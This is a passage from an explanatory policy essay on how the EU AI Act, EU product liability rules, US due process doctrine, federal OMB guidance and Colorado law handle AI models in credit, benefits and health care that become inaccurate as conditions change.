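Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change to the system that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Examples in Recital 128 are a new operating system or software architecture. The recovery in the applicant's trade is not a substantial modification, however inaccurate it makes the model, because the system itself has not changed.

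Under the EU AI Act, a provider that retrains its model on recent loans without having planned to may need a new assessment, while a provider that leaves the outdated model alone does not. The Act could therefore make it cheaper to leave a model outdated than to repair it. The difference should be modest for credit scoring, because providers of these models assess themselves instead of paying an outside body. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct it, even if that requires a new assessment.

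Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment after a change that the provider determined in advance and documented. The provider could plan to retrain every three months on the previous two years of loans, and to release a new version only if its estimates were within two percentage points of the observed default rate for each type of employment. The FDA approves similar change plans for medical software. If authorities also accepted a plan to retrain "when necessary", providers could make almost any change without a new assessment.

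### The right to an explanation

The lender will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. In the earlier cases, the hospital patients and many of the job applicants never learned that a system was used. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which an employee has a genuine say.

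Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For that, the applicant on short contracts would need to know when the provider last tested the model on people like her and what it found. Article 86 mentions neither, and a lender could explain her 14% score clearly without disclosing either.

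### What applies now

The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports. The main dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most bans on particular uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy, logging and deployer duties for credit, hiring, education and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
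| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Commission must also publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before most providers will need a plan. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template.

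The start date of Articles 72, 73 and 86 is less clear, because the amendment postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and these articles are elsewhere. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as that article's start date, but the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Another clause exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On the most natural reading, someone refused a loan in 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 86, though a court could disagree. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to keep preparing in the meantime.

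Under the exemption for older systems, a private lender that starts using a model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Yet models that nobody updates are the most likely to become outdated.

### Compensation for injury but not for a refused loan

The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies, which authorities enforce. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people a claim for compensation. It applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The directive expressly treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product, but it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

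Suppose a new disease makes a European hospital's sepsis alert miss a patient, who suffers permanent kidney damage. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she has to show that the software was defective and caused the damage. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

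- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Directive's recitals include products that lack a legally required means of logging.
- The product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that a patient still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules would help a patient who cannot prove that an alert would have led to earlier treatment, but she would still need evidence that it probably would have.

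A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was needed to keep the product safe and that the manufacturer could have supplied. Under that wording, a provider that knew a new disease had made its alert unreliable could be liable for not updating the software. However, the recitals mainly concern security updates, and courts have not yet decided whether the duty includes retraining a model.

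The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create a claim. A person wrongly refused a loan, a job or a grant therefore cannot claim compensation under it, even if a shift plainly caused the refusal. The Commission proposed a companion law on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. People refused in this way have to rely on national law and data protection law.

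### Due process in American government decisions

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the Constitution forbids government agencies to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing and set out a test for what process a person is due. As *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, a court considers what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and weighs these against the cost and burden for the government.

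A shift raises the risk of a wrong decision, so it can change the outcome of this test. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant $2,000, and a human check costs $100 and catches every mistake. If 2% of refusals are wrong, checking 100 of them costs $10,000 and prevents $4,000 of losses. If a shift raises the error rate to 10%, the same checks prevent $20,000 of losses. Courts do not reduce hardship to a dollar figure, but an agency that defended its procedure with an old error rate would have a weaker case once that rate had risen.

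One such claim succeeded in 2016, when a federal judge ruled that a formula Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets for disabled people was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Loomis lost his challenge in Wisconsin the same year. A formula that sets the amount of a benefit is easier to challenge than one that is only part of a judge's reasoning.

Landau and her colleagues held a two-day workshop in January 2024 with officials, companies, researchers and lawyers who represent people in disputes with agencies. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the organisers' summary, the main finding was that designers can make advanced systems contestable, although it is difficult. Agencies should not use techniques that make it impossible. Several of the 17 recommendations address changing conditions:

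- Agencies should keep evaluating a system after deployment, because both the software and the situations in which they use it may change.
- They should be able to reproduce any past decision, which requires version control and thorough records.
- They should track the number and nature of challenges and be prepared to stop using the system.
- People should be able to present relevant evidence that the model ignores. If the law asks whether treatment is medically necessary, the model's factors are not the only way to show that it is.

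The last recommendation would let people use overruling evidence, which is the loan applicant's best chance after a concept shift. Counting how many people challenge decisions is less reliable, since complaints did little to reveal the bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks.

The recommendations also cover systems that only advise officials. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan programme that accepts only credit scores above 580. A loan officer who turns down an applicant with exactly 580 has not really made a decision.

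### Instructions to federal agencies

The workshop's recommendations built on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That April, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets the current rules for most federal agencies. These rules are strictest for *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

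Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely impact and keep monitoring them. The monitoring must cover changes in the context and the data as well as in the system itself. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce these practices or stop using the systems, but senior officials can grant waivers.

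There is little public evidence of how well agencies comply. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an OMB inventory, updated in April 2026, that lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. These totals show that agencies are classifying their systems, but not that they monitor them or that anyone has won an appeal. Inventories can also be incomplete. In 2023, under different rules, the Government Accountability Office found gaps or mistakes in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so a person refused a benefit generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

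### Colorado's uncertain law

Some states have tried to regulate private companies too. Landau and colleagues counted twelve states that had laws on automated profiling as of March 2024, but none of those laws gave consumers a right to challenge the accuracy of a decision. Colorado passed a broader AI law two months later. Under its 2024 text, a person who was refused a loan, a job or a home could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

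That text also required most deployers to assess a high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a deliberate and substantial change to it. If conditions changed but the system did not, only the annual assessment would apply, and it could come almost a year late, like New York's hiring audits. Because the assessment would look for discrimination, it might also miss a problem tied to the loan applicant's trade, which is not a protected characteristic.

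Colorado's law was originally due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a replacement, lawmakers postponed the law to 30 June 2026. The governor and business groups continued to seek changes. The 2024 text is therefore a poor guide to a person's current rights in Colorado unless it is checked against later legislation.

### A dossier that courts could review

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a duty, enforceable by courts, for federal agencies that rely on AI systems to make rules or decide cases. An agency would have to add a *Model and System Dossier* to the record that judges review. The dossier would cover the system's role and data, its test results for different groups, attempts to make it fail, the monitoring plan, every change to the system and the officials responsible. The agency would also have to explain what its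 supplier refused to disclose. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts mail.

In the monitoring plan, the agency would specify how it detects distribution shift, what result triggers a review and how it will retrain or adjust the system. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may misjudge claims about long Covid. A refused claimant could argue in court that the monitoring was inadequate without first proving that the model was wrong about her. Ewert won in a similar way, by showing that Canada's prison service had not checked its tools.

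Caputo would separately require agencies to give notice of *material model changes* and explain their expected impact. These are updates that substantially alter the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the system's basic structure. Like the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, this duty covers only changes to the system. If an agency set its threshold at a five-point change in the approval rate, it would have to explain an update that cut the rate from 40% to 33%, but not the same fall caused by a new illness, unless its monitoring plan required it. Agencies could close this gap by applying the threshold to the monthly approval rate whatever the cause of the change, which they may not know at first.

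Under what Caputo calls *deference to audit*, if an agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable instead of evaluating the model themselves. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. The presumption would give agencies a good reason to pay for audits. But an outdated audit could protect an outdated model, so the presumption should lapse when the model changes or a monitoring result crosses the agency's own threshold.

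If the agency loses, the court has to choose a remedy. Setting aside every decision made with the system could overwhelm the agency and affect millions of people, including many whose cases were decided correctly. Caputo thinks it may often be better to leave the decisions in force while the agency fixes the fault. He adds that a court may have to set them aside if the system consistently refused eligible people. Waiting for a fix is harder for a claimant with no income than for the agency, so a court that leaves the decisions in force should at least set a deadline.

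### Cost, paperwork and enforcement

Caputo acknowledges that his own proposal could cost too much. He blames layers of procedure for making American government slow, citing a recent revision of an air quality standard that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. A dossier could add another layer. He replies that an agency can reuse one audit for many decisions, so the cost should grow more slowly than the amount of work. He accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to the complexity of the models. His reply is convincing for large systems, since a $500,000 audit adds 50 cents to each of a million decisions. For 500 decisions it adds $1,000 each, and an agency making so few decisions might do better without a model.

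Organisations can also produce documents without changing what they do. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the AI Act reports that they repeatedly lack the evidence the Act requires, and that many assume providing it is the vendor's job. Canada's prison service assured Ewert for years that it was reviewing its tools. Regulators can make empty paperwork harder to produce by asking for results instead of plans, such as the date of the last test, the people it covered and the error rate. An auditor can then repeat the test. Caputo suggests checking whether officials approve the system's recommendations faster than they could have read the files. An organisation could still choose a test it expects to pass, so regulators would need to specify which groups the test must cover.

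Weak enforcement is the most serious of these objections. New York City's regulator missed most of the possible breaches of the city's hiring law that state auditors found. The 2024 text of Colorado's law allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce it. European authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, but they must first discover the breach.

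The law could also let the people affected enforce the rules, as Caputo's dossier would for federal decisions. The EU has added the AI Act to the laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. Such an organisation could represent every refused applicant from one trade and present evidence about all of them together. It would still have to prove that the lender or provider had breached a duty, and it could not rely on most of the high-risk duties before December 2027.
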